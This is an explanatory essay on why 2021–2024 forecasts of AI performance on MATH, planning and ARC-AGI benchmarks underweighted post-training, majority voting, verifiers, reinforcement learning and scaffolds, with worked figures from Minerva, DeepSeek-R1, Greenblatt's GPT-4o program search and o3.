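# Why forecasters underweighted tool use and test-time compute on weak base models

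## What a base model is and what is added to it

Since 2021, forecasters have published dated, numerical predictions of how well AI systems would do at mathematics, programming, hacking and biology. Many of the predictions that came due between 2022 and 2025 were too low, and some were too high. These systems are large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue a piece of text. By 2025, few people used such a network on its own. Developers trained it further, let it reason at length in writing, connected it to other software, or ran it many times and kept one result. Why did so many forecasts treat a model's first, unaided answer as a guide to what it would soon do?

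Forecasters underweighted tool use and test-time compute partly because most people saw only a model's first answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) noted that users and developers often allow a model only one attempt at a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, that first answer had improved for about a decade mainly because training runs grew. Extending the training trend was therefore a sensible way to forecast. The survey also found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from further training of the base model and from extra computation at the time of use. Forecasters who held the ceiling assumption (that the base model fixes what a system can do and later additions change it little) left both out of their projections.

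### The base model

A base model is the neural network that pretraining produces. In pretraining, a developer has the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

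A base model continues text. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or the next question on the exam. Post-training is all later training, including instruction tuning on examples of good answers and several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. Post-training changes the model's weights. Everything else that developers add (prompts, tools, surrounding software, repeated attempts) changes only what happens while the model runs. Most of these additions use test-time compute, which is computation done while answering, for longer reasoning, more attempts or more steps.

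### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The simplest addition is a better prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, in front of each question. With no change to its weights, Google's PaLM 540B then set a record of 56.5% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second network to check its answers. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out the steps gives a model more computation before it answers and lets it build on intermediate results. Writing out steps doesn't make up for missing skill, though. The much smaller UL2-20B scored 4.1% with the same eight examples.

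A tool call is text in an agreed format that outside software treats as an instruction. The software runs a program or a web search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The model can use an interpreter for long multiplication, for example, and a search engine for recent facts. It still has to make a sensible call at the right moment and use the result, and tools don't improve its ability to do either.

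The software that manages all this is the scaffold. It prompts the model repeatedly, runs its tool calls and keeps a record of earlier steps, so that a model that can only emit text can work through a task over dozens of turns. A scaffold's contribution is hard to isolate, but Brown and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public code repositories, give some idea of it. In one open-source scaffold, GPT-4o fixed 24% of the bugs in a single attempt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7%. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43% using both models in a different scaffold. Combining the models may account for some of that difference, and the scaffold presumably accounts for much of the rest.

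### Many attempts at one problem

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question yields different answers on different runs. This makes it possible to ask for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@k. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. To get a correct answer that often, the user needs a perfect verifier. A verifier is anything that can tell a correct attempt from a wrong one, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker for a proof.

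This calculation applies to a single problem, not a benchmark average. A model that scores 2% on a benchmark may have a 2% chance of solving each problem, in which case a hundred attempts would greatly raise its score. Or it may solve 2% of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would not help. The score is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to what more attempts would bring. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set out the standard way to measure pass@k. For each problem, the tester draws *n* samples, more than *k*, and counts the *c* correct ones. The tester then computes the chance that *k* samples picked at random from the *n* include a correct one, which is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and averages the results over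 all problems. Putting an estimated *p* into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives a biased result.

Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code, was tested in 2021 on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. At that time, none of the forecasts that later proved too low had reached the dates they were made for.

These figures also show why "weak" has to be defined for a particular task. A weak base model is one whose single direct answer usually fails on that task. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny open base model, solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. On competitive programming problems, the whole Pythia family, including a model 75 times larger, scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspected that the training data contained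 too little code. Some of the 57% may also be lucky guesses, since a guess can match a short numerical answer but can hardly produce a program that passes a suite of tests. When the researchers read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems from a far better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over 90% of the reasoning held up, but that is little evidence about Pythia's reasoning.

### Picking the right attempt

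Without a perfect verifier, somebody or something has to choose. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the programming problems with one sample. With a hundred samples it solved 44.5% when the researchers kept the one to which the model had given the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they kept one that passed the unit tests. The samples were equally good in both cases, so the verifier made the whole difference. (The tests that chose the answer were also the tests that graded it, so 77.5% is a best case.)

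When answers can't be checked automatically, a common substitute is majority voting, in which the model samples many answers and the most common one is used. With this method, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, using 40 samples per question and no additional training. The method relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers.

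Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If the other 70% is spread over dozens of wrong answers, none above 5%, then in a hundred votes the right answer gets about 30 and its nearest rival about 5, so the right answer almost always wins. Now suppose that one tempting wrong answer comes up 35% of the time and the rest are scattered. The wrong answer leads on average, and its lead becomes more certain with more votes. The right answer wins about 27% of the time with a hundred votes and 2 or 3% with a thousand, both worse than the 30% from a single attempt. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. With enough votes, the right answer wins if it is more likely than every single wrong answer, and loses if some wrong answer is more likely. On a test that mixes both kinds of question, accuracy can rise with the number of votes and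 then fall, as the paper found with GPT-3.5.

The gains from voting therefore level off early. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the largest improvement from either majority voting or selection by a trained scoring model was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Automatic checks have faults too. In one programming benchmark, 35 of 122 problems had reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests. For this reason, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats the verifier's error rate as something to measure before deciding how much to rely on it.

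In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-cost models a hundred programming problems each and drew three candidate programs per problem. At least one candidate was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. Choosing candidates by the example tests in the problem statement produced 453 correct submissions. Asking the same model to judge its own candidates produced 376, largely because the judging step often returned no choice. The researchers also tested tasks that involve operating apps or a computer terminal. Actions in these tasks change the environment, so a bad attempt can't simply be thrown away. The researchers therefore had each model compare plans before acting or review its work along the way, but none of their methods raised the average score. Many runs broke down before carrying out any plan, so the value of planning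 itself remains unclear.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier during training. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the attempts that led to correct answers more likely. Unlike the other additions described here, RLVR changes the model's weights. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, mostly come from this kind of training.

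In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied RLVR directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with public weights. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of the 16 attempts are correct, training reinforces each of those with a weight of about +2.6 and discourages each of the other fourteen with a weight of about −0.4. The training included no examples of good reasoning. As it progressed, the model's answers grew much longer, and its single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised the score to 86.7%. Because the longer answers used more test-time compute, the 62-point gain in the single-attempt score reflects both RLVR and test-time compute.

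If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score equals the average, every push is zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. At a 2% success rate, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts is correct is about 28%, but at one in a million it is practically zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this lack of signal as the reason standard RLVR may stay within what the base model could already reach.

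Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained versions caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find on its first attempt the answers that the base model could already find over many. That is still a very large change for forecasters, because benchmarks usually score the first answer.

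### Where the effect can be measured

Companies seldom disclose their base models. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, by Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came in post-training. Outsiders can't check that, or tell how much of a new product's gain came from a stronger base model and how much from better additions. Lambert has firmer evidence from an open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average score his team raised from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

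Clean measurements come from experiments that hold one model fixed and vary what surrounds it, and from models with open weights. They let researchers estimate a compute-equivalent gain (how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement) or an elicitation gap (how far a test fell short of what the same model can do with better prompts, tools or training). For most commercial systems that beat a forecast, researchers have to infer what comes from the base model and what comes from the additions.

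### How a forecast is judged

Forecasts of AI progress come mostly in two forms. One gives a probability that something will happen by a date. The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. One in ten events given a 10% chance ought to happen, so it takes a long run of surprises, rather than a single one, to show that 10% was the wrong number.

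The other form is a median, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. A good forecaster's medians are too low half the time, so a result above the median is weak evidence of error. An outcome outside a range that the forecaster called 90% likely is stronger evidence, and so are many medians that miss on the same side. But those misses may share a cause. If one new training method raises mathematics, programming and science scores in the same year, three low forecasts are closer to one mistake than to three. A published median is also often the middle answer from a group, in which case up to half the group gave a higher number.

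## The MATH benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a new collection of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. That summer, a group of paid forecasters gave a median forecast of 12.7% for the best score by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, achieved by Google's Minerva model. Google's published results show that more than half of the extra points came from further training on mathematical text, most of the rest from majority voting, and none from tools.

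### The extrapolation to 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) divides the benchmark into 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Every problem has a short final answer that a program can grade. The researchers gave 20 of the test problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

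The models did far worse, and making them larger barely helped. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters (the network's weights) scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. From results like these, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points:

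accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(parameters)

The two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce the estimate. A fifteenfold increase in parameters, or 1.18 tenfold steps, added 1.5 points, so *b* is about 1.3 points per step. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 steps, which raises the parameter count from 1.5 billion to roughly 10^35, compared with 5.4 × 10^11 for PaLM, the model Google built Minerva from.

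The exponent is sensitive to small changes in the scores. With 5,000 questions, a score near 6% has a standard error of about a third of a point. If the smallest model had scored half a point lower, the same calculation would give about 10^29 parameters, and half a point higher would give about 10^48. All of these sizes are far out of reach, so the conclusion that size alone wouldn't solve MATH holds for any of them.

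The trend line's forecast depends on what the line holds constant. The GPT-2 models all trained on the same material, answered without writing out any working, and submitted one answer per problem. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that changing the training material could matter more than size. Their 0.1-billion-parameter model, first trained on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, slightly outscored a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that hadn't had that training. They wrote that large gains would need new algorithms, but they didn't say how soon those might arrive or predict that scores would stay low.

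In 2021, forecasters also had some reason to discount step-by-step working. When the researchers had the largest GPT-2 write a full solution before its answer, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one early mistake threw off the rest of the solution. Another GPT-2 model, shown a correct solution with only the final answer missing, got that answer only about 40% of the time. The researchers did expect working to help once models made fewer mistakes.

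### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. About 60 to 70 participants gave probability distributions for the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. For MATH, the medians were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%.

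These forecasts looked bold at the time. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that even the top of his own range for 2025 might not have included 50%. He was curious how the forecasters had got their numbers, but little of their reasoning seems to have survived. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), recalled that Hypermind's interface displayed the current score next to the question, and suspected that this led less-informed forecasters to predict lower scores.

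| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported in 2023 that the forecasters had considered even a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

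The MMLU miss had little to do with tools or test-time compute. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) attributes the winning score to DeepMind's Chinchilla, prompted with a few example questions. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, which had scored 60%. The improvement came from better pretraining, so a forecaster who held the ceiling assumption could still have forecast the MMLU score correctly by predicting the base model correctly.

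The MATH result also involved some luck. Google released Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed, apparently by coincidence. If Minerva had come out a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The forecasts for 2023 and 2024 would still have proved too low, since Minerva's score was already well above their medians.

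### Where Minerva's score came from

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued training three sizes of PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, about half from web pages and half from scientific papers. This text kept the formulas, which earlier collections often lost when software cleaned up the pages. At test time, the researchers used a step-by-step prompt with four worked examples and gave the model no calculator. For the majority-vote scores, the largest model answered each problem 64 times and the smaller ones 256 times.

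| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the further training added 24.8 points and voting another 16.7. The forecast would have been wrong even without voting, because the model's score of 33.6% was well over twice the median forecast and far above the 20% that forecasters had thought extremely unlikely. Even the smallest Minerva model beat the median with a single answer per problem. OpenAI's publicly available davinci-002 also beat it, scoring 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it under the same conditions.

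Minerva's further training on mathematical text probably accounts for most of the forecast's error. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't give a voted score on MATH for PaLM, the model without that training. Voting multiplied Minerva's scores by between 1.5 and 1.8, and the same factors would raise the largest PaLM's score from 8.8% to somewhere between 13% and 16%. That is a rough guess, but it is close to the forecast.

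The further training was more of the next-token prediction PaLM had already gone through, so it's best understood as producing a better base model. A forecaster could have missed it without any view about scaffolds or repeated sampling. Underestimating voting is the part of the error that fits the ceiling assumption. Voting helped so much that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva with it beat the 540-billion-parameter Minerva without it by almost ten points.

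The effect of step-by-step working is harder to isolate. PaLM and Minerva were both given the worked examples, so both single-answer scores already include that effect, and the paper reports no MATH scores without the working. Working wasn't enough by itself, since PaLM scored only 8.8% with it. But the further training may have helped largely by making the working reliable. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved and the 8-billion-parameter one didn't. The smaller model reasoned incorrectly in 82 of them and miscalculated in 70. It jumped to an answer without enough working in only four.

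The extrapolation to 10^35 parameters looks fairly accurate on its own terms. The GPT-2 trend line puts a 540-billion-parameter model at about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 models had trained on mathematics exercises and MATH problems, while PaLM had only the four examples. The slope was steeper for Minerva, whose single-answer accuracy rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size from the smallest model to the largest. On that line, a model would reach 40% at around 2 trillion parameters. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had already passed 40%, with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the 2021 estimate.

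The researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the test. They took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's votes agreed most, searched the mathematical web pages for them, and found none. They then changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and accuracy did not consistently drop. They estimated that about 8% of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, which is too few to make the forecast accurate.

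Voting still left many correct answers unused. The 62-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct answary in 256 attempts on 84.5% of problems. The researchers estimated that this figure was still above 68% after excluding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, while voting scored 43.4%. More votes would hardly have closed that gap, because 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy that voting could reach.

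### Were the forecasters bad at this?

Steinhardt considered early on that the contest's design might have weakened the forecasts. The prize pool for each benchmark was $5,000, spread over four dates, so the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. He later wrote that these forecasters either hadn't seemed especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried hard enough.

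There is reason not to put too much weight on the interface's limit as an explanation for the miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record, hadn't reached that limit on this question, yet his published predictions missed by even more than the crowd's. He said he would probably have put more weight on high scores in a more flexible format, but he was about 90% confident that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

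The other reason is a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its record and its interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution. They gave roughly a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than Minerva's 50.3%. Hypermind's crowd had put its median for 2025 at 52%, so the better-paid specialists were more pessimistic.

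Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He may be right, but he based this on his own expectations and on conversations with colleagues, and hardly anyone had written down a numerical forecast in advance.

Forecasters seem to have underweighted step-by-step prompting and majority voting more because of the contest's timing than out of laziness. The contest closed in September 2021, and the papers that made both techniques standard practice came out in 2022. The best evidence about MATH at the time also suggested that step-by-step prompting wouldn't help.

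They could still have left more room for methods that nobody had tried. At that point, researchers had tested only a few models on MATH, and mostly by asking for the answer directly. New benchmarks often see one very large early gain. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A reader of Steinhardt's results raised that example and thought that even 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, while admitting that this was easy to say afterwards. A median near 13% was defensible on what people knew. Treating anything over 20% as nearly impossible was much harder to defend. (Superforecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also failed to anticipate Minerva in their first round of forecasts.)

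### Forecasting by counting the additions

For the following year's forecast, Steinhardt and his research group tried to list the improvements that were still possible. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he attributed Minerva's success to step-by-step prompting, more mathematical data, model size and voting. He estimated that choosing better among samples might add 8 points, and conceivably 25. More training data might add about 5, better prompting another 3 to 5, and a better-trained base model about 4. He also considered past rates of progress and allowed for his earlier forecasts having been too low. His median for June 2023 was 73%. The forecast was 74% on the forecasting site Metaculus and 64.1% on Hypermind.

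A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics scored 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* he guessed that about 11 points of the gain came from GPT-4 being a larger and better-trained base model, and about 8 more from fine-tuning it on its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. One good forecast can't establish that a method works, and much of this gain came from the base model again. Still, listing the additions one by one was enough to remove the previous year's large underestimate.

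The score also depended on which methods the question allowed. The same paper used a trained verifier to choose among samples, which added roughly another 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the verifier's training data broke the contest's rules. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, and commenters on Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that should count. One argued that a short program can try a thousand candidate answers, so the test stops measuring problem-solving, and that a no-calculator rule had existed since early 2022. Another could find no such rule in the text of the Metaculus question. The code interpreter score was nearly 15 points higher than the one Steinhardt counted, so a forecaster needed to know which tools the judges would allow.

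MATH no longer distinguishes between the best systems. By 2025 the top scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, had passed 97%. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted a median of 52% for that year, with a range of about 40% to 60%.

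## Predictions in 2023 and 2024 that language models had reached a limit

While scores on MATH were climbing, several well-known researchers argued that language models were close to the limit of what they could do. They seldom gave a number or a date, so their predictions need to be separated carefully from their arguments. Most were right that base models lacked something important. Their main mistake was misjudging how hard it would be to add.

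### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument. Language models are auto-regressive, which means that they write one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, supposed that every token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

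P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is right about 13% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that auto-regressive models were "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent and that an answer never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" when the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed him that month (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

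The assumption about recovery matters more. If the model catches and fixes nine errors in ten and the rest are permanent, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per token. A 200-token answer is then right about 82% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would still almost always fail. If mistakes instead stay fixable, and a model that has gone wrong has a 9% chance of getting back on track at each later token, the chance of being on track settles at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 90%, however long the answer gets. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) treats which assumption holds as an empirical question about the systems people run.

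LeCun's formula describes GPT-2 fairly well, since its early mistakes seemed to spoil the solutions it wrote out on MATH. It fits stronger models less well. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model working step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. DeepSeek-R1's answers became both longer and more accurate during training, whereas the formula predicts that longer answers will be less accurate if the error rate is fixed. Training may also have lowered the error rate, so this doesn't prove that self-correction caused the improvement. The formula also covers only a single attempt. With a 13% chance of success per attempt, twenty attempts and a perfect verifier would give a correct answer about 94% of the time.

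LeCun's predictions were vaguer than his formula. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a set of notes on a May 2023 talk, records a "bold prediction" that auto-regressive models would have a very short shelf life and mentions five years, which would run until May 2028. In October 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that more size and more data would not fix these models' poor reasoning and planning. He told Fridman that systems able to plan their answers would appear over the next few years, but with a design "extremely different" from auto-regressive models. They would search among abstract representations for a good answer before turning it into words.

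Systems that plan their answers appeared sooner than LeCun's interview suggested. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, six months later. The redesign was unnecessary, at least for mathematics and code, since DeepSeek-R1 still writes one token at a time. LeCun had objected that such a network spends the same computation on every token, however hard the question, but reasoning models get around this by writing more when a problem is harder.

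His March 2024 list of things that language models were "not good for" has proved least accurate. It included reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines. By then, GPT-4 with a code interpreter could solve most problems in the MATH benchmark.

LeCun has kept his conclusion but changed where he says the limit lies. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he again called autoregressive language models "doomed" in September 2025. By July 2026, Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, was reporting his view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. In Seoul that October, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that they do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but are weak on the physical world. That may be right, but it's much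 narrower than his 2024 claim.

### Planning

Many others shared LeCun's view on planning. Willison (2023) quoted Jeremy Howard, a prominent AI educator, as saying that nearly everybody agreed current language models were not a path to superintelligence, and that planning was the piece visibly missing.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made a testable version of the claim in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that auto-regressive models can't make or check plans by themselves, and recommended a loop in which the model proposes plans and an outside verifier checks them.

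The group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocksworld, in which the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. When o1-preview came out, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of the standard problems, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. On a version that keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while no ordinary model had reached 5%. On longer problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved only about 24%. Conventional planning software solves all of these problems quickly and at almost no cost.

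The researchers called this a huge improvement that still fell well short of reliable planning. They also put o1 in a new category, "large reasoning models", so its results didn't contradict their claim about language models. The disguised problems are the most informative part of the test because a model can't do well on them by remembering Blocksworld solutions. The jump from under 5% to over half suggests that o1-preview had gained something more general than a better memory for the benchmark, but the results on longer problems suggest that it still lacked a dependable procedure.

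### ARC-AGI and the GPT-4o program search

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI to measure whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and asks for the transformed version of a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competition, reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of the published test puzzles and 5% of an unpublished set when simply asked for the answers.

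Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the competition on June 11, 2024, with just over $1 million in prizes. That day, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how likely the biggest model was to score 80% on ARC-AGI within a year. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical", though he wouldn't rule it out. Knoop expected the benchmark to take years to solve.

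These predictions rested on a theory of what language models do. Chollet thought that they store a vast number of small solution programs and fetch whichever fits the question. He thought that more training adds more programs, but that solving a new puzzle requires assembling a new program on the spot. Patel told him that some friends in the field thought this ability would be fairly straightforward to add within a couple of years, by using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet replied that it was "the very hard and unobvious part". The friends had more or less described RLVR, and o1-preview came out three months after this exchange.

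Chollet didn't hold the ceiling assumption, though. He expected the winning system to search through many candidate programs, guided by a neural network, and he considered a code interpreter a legitimate part of that system.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was already trying something similar. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the procedure for each puzzle:

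1. He showed GPT-4o the grids as images and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 Python programs that might carry out the transformation.
2. He ran every program on the example pairs and picked the 12 whose output came closest.
3. He showed GPT-4o what those 12 had actually produced and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. He kept the programs that got all the examples right, ran them on the new grid, and submitted the three most common answers.

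The example pairs served as an imperfect verifier, since a program can fit three examples and still have the wrong rule. The system solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public test set, with a standard error of 5 points. The project took Greenblatt six days and about $40,000 in OpenAI fees.

With 1,024 programs per puzzle, his early prompt scored 25% and his best prompt 30%. Each doubling of programs added about 3 points. All the first-round programs together reached 37%, and corrections raised that to 50%. He estimated that without corrections, reaching 50% would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with his best prompt and 1.5 million with the early one. Some of the weakness he was making up for had little to do with reasoning, because GPT-4o often misread the colours in the grids and made off-by-one errors in its code.

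Greenblatt called the result a new record, then qualified the claim. The earlier record of 34% was on private puzzles, and the system that set it had scored above 50% on the public ones. GPT-4o had also probably seen the public puzzles in training, since they were on GitHub. His result on puzzles outside the public set is therefore better evidence. On those, a version that generated 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 5%. Both used the same weights, so the elicitation gap was at least 38 points.

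People disagreed about how much of the result was due to GPT-4o. One commenter argued that a human had studied the benchmark and designed an algorithm for it, so the model did only some of the work. Greenblatt answered that nobody says human engineers can't do engineering because they went to school and use design software. ARC Prize noted that brute-force search with no AI can solve at least half of the benchmark. But Greenblatt pointed out that a few thousand random Python programs would solve practically none of it. GPT-4o must therefore have been guiding the search towards sensible programs.

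Chollet regarded the experiment as an instance of the program search he had recommended. That's a reasonable reading, but it means his view of language models gave little guidance about what people could soon do with one. LeCun was more critical of such methods. *Meta's AI Boss Just Called LLMs 'Simplistic'* reports that he likened systems that generate masses of text and have a second network pick the best to "writing a program without knowing how to write a program". Greenblatt's system came close to doing that literally, but it chose programs by running them, which is a much better check than scoring them with a second network.

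### o3 at two levels of compute

The early evidence on reasoning models seemed to favour Chollet. ARC Prize tested o1-preview in September 2024 and found that it solved 18% of the unpublished puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, solved 14% in less than a tenth of the time. ARC Prize predicted that systems like o1 would do better where they could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning, but would still struggle with problems that required new reasoning on the spot. Scaffolds were doing better. Jeremy Berman tried to improve on Greenblatt's method by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet evolve its solutions over several rounds (*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*). He scored 53%, the highest score before o3, according to *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

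On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, at two levels of compute.

| System | Score on ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | 14% |
| o1-preview, asked directly | 18% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program search | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Berman's scaffold | 53% |
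| o3, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |

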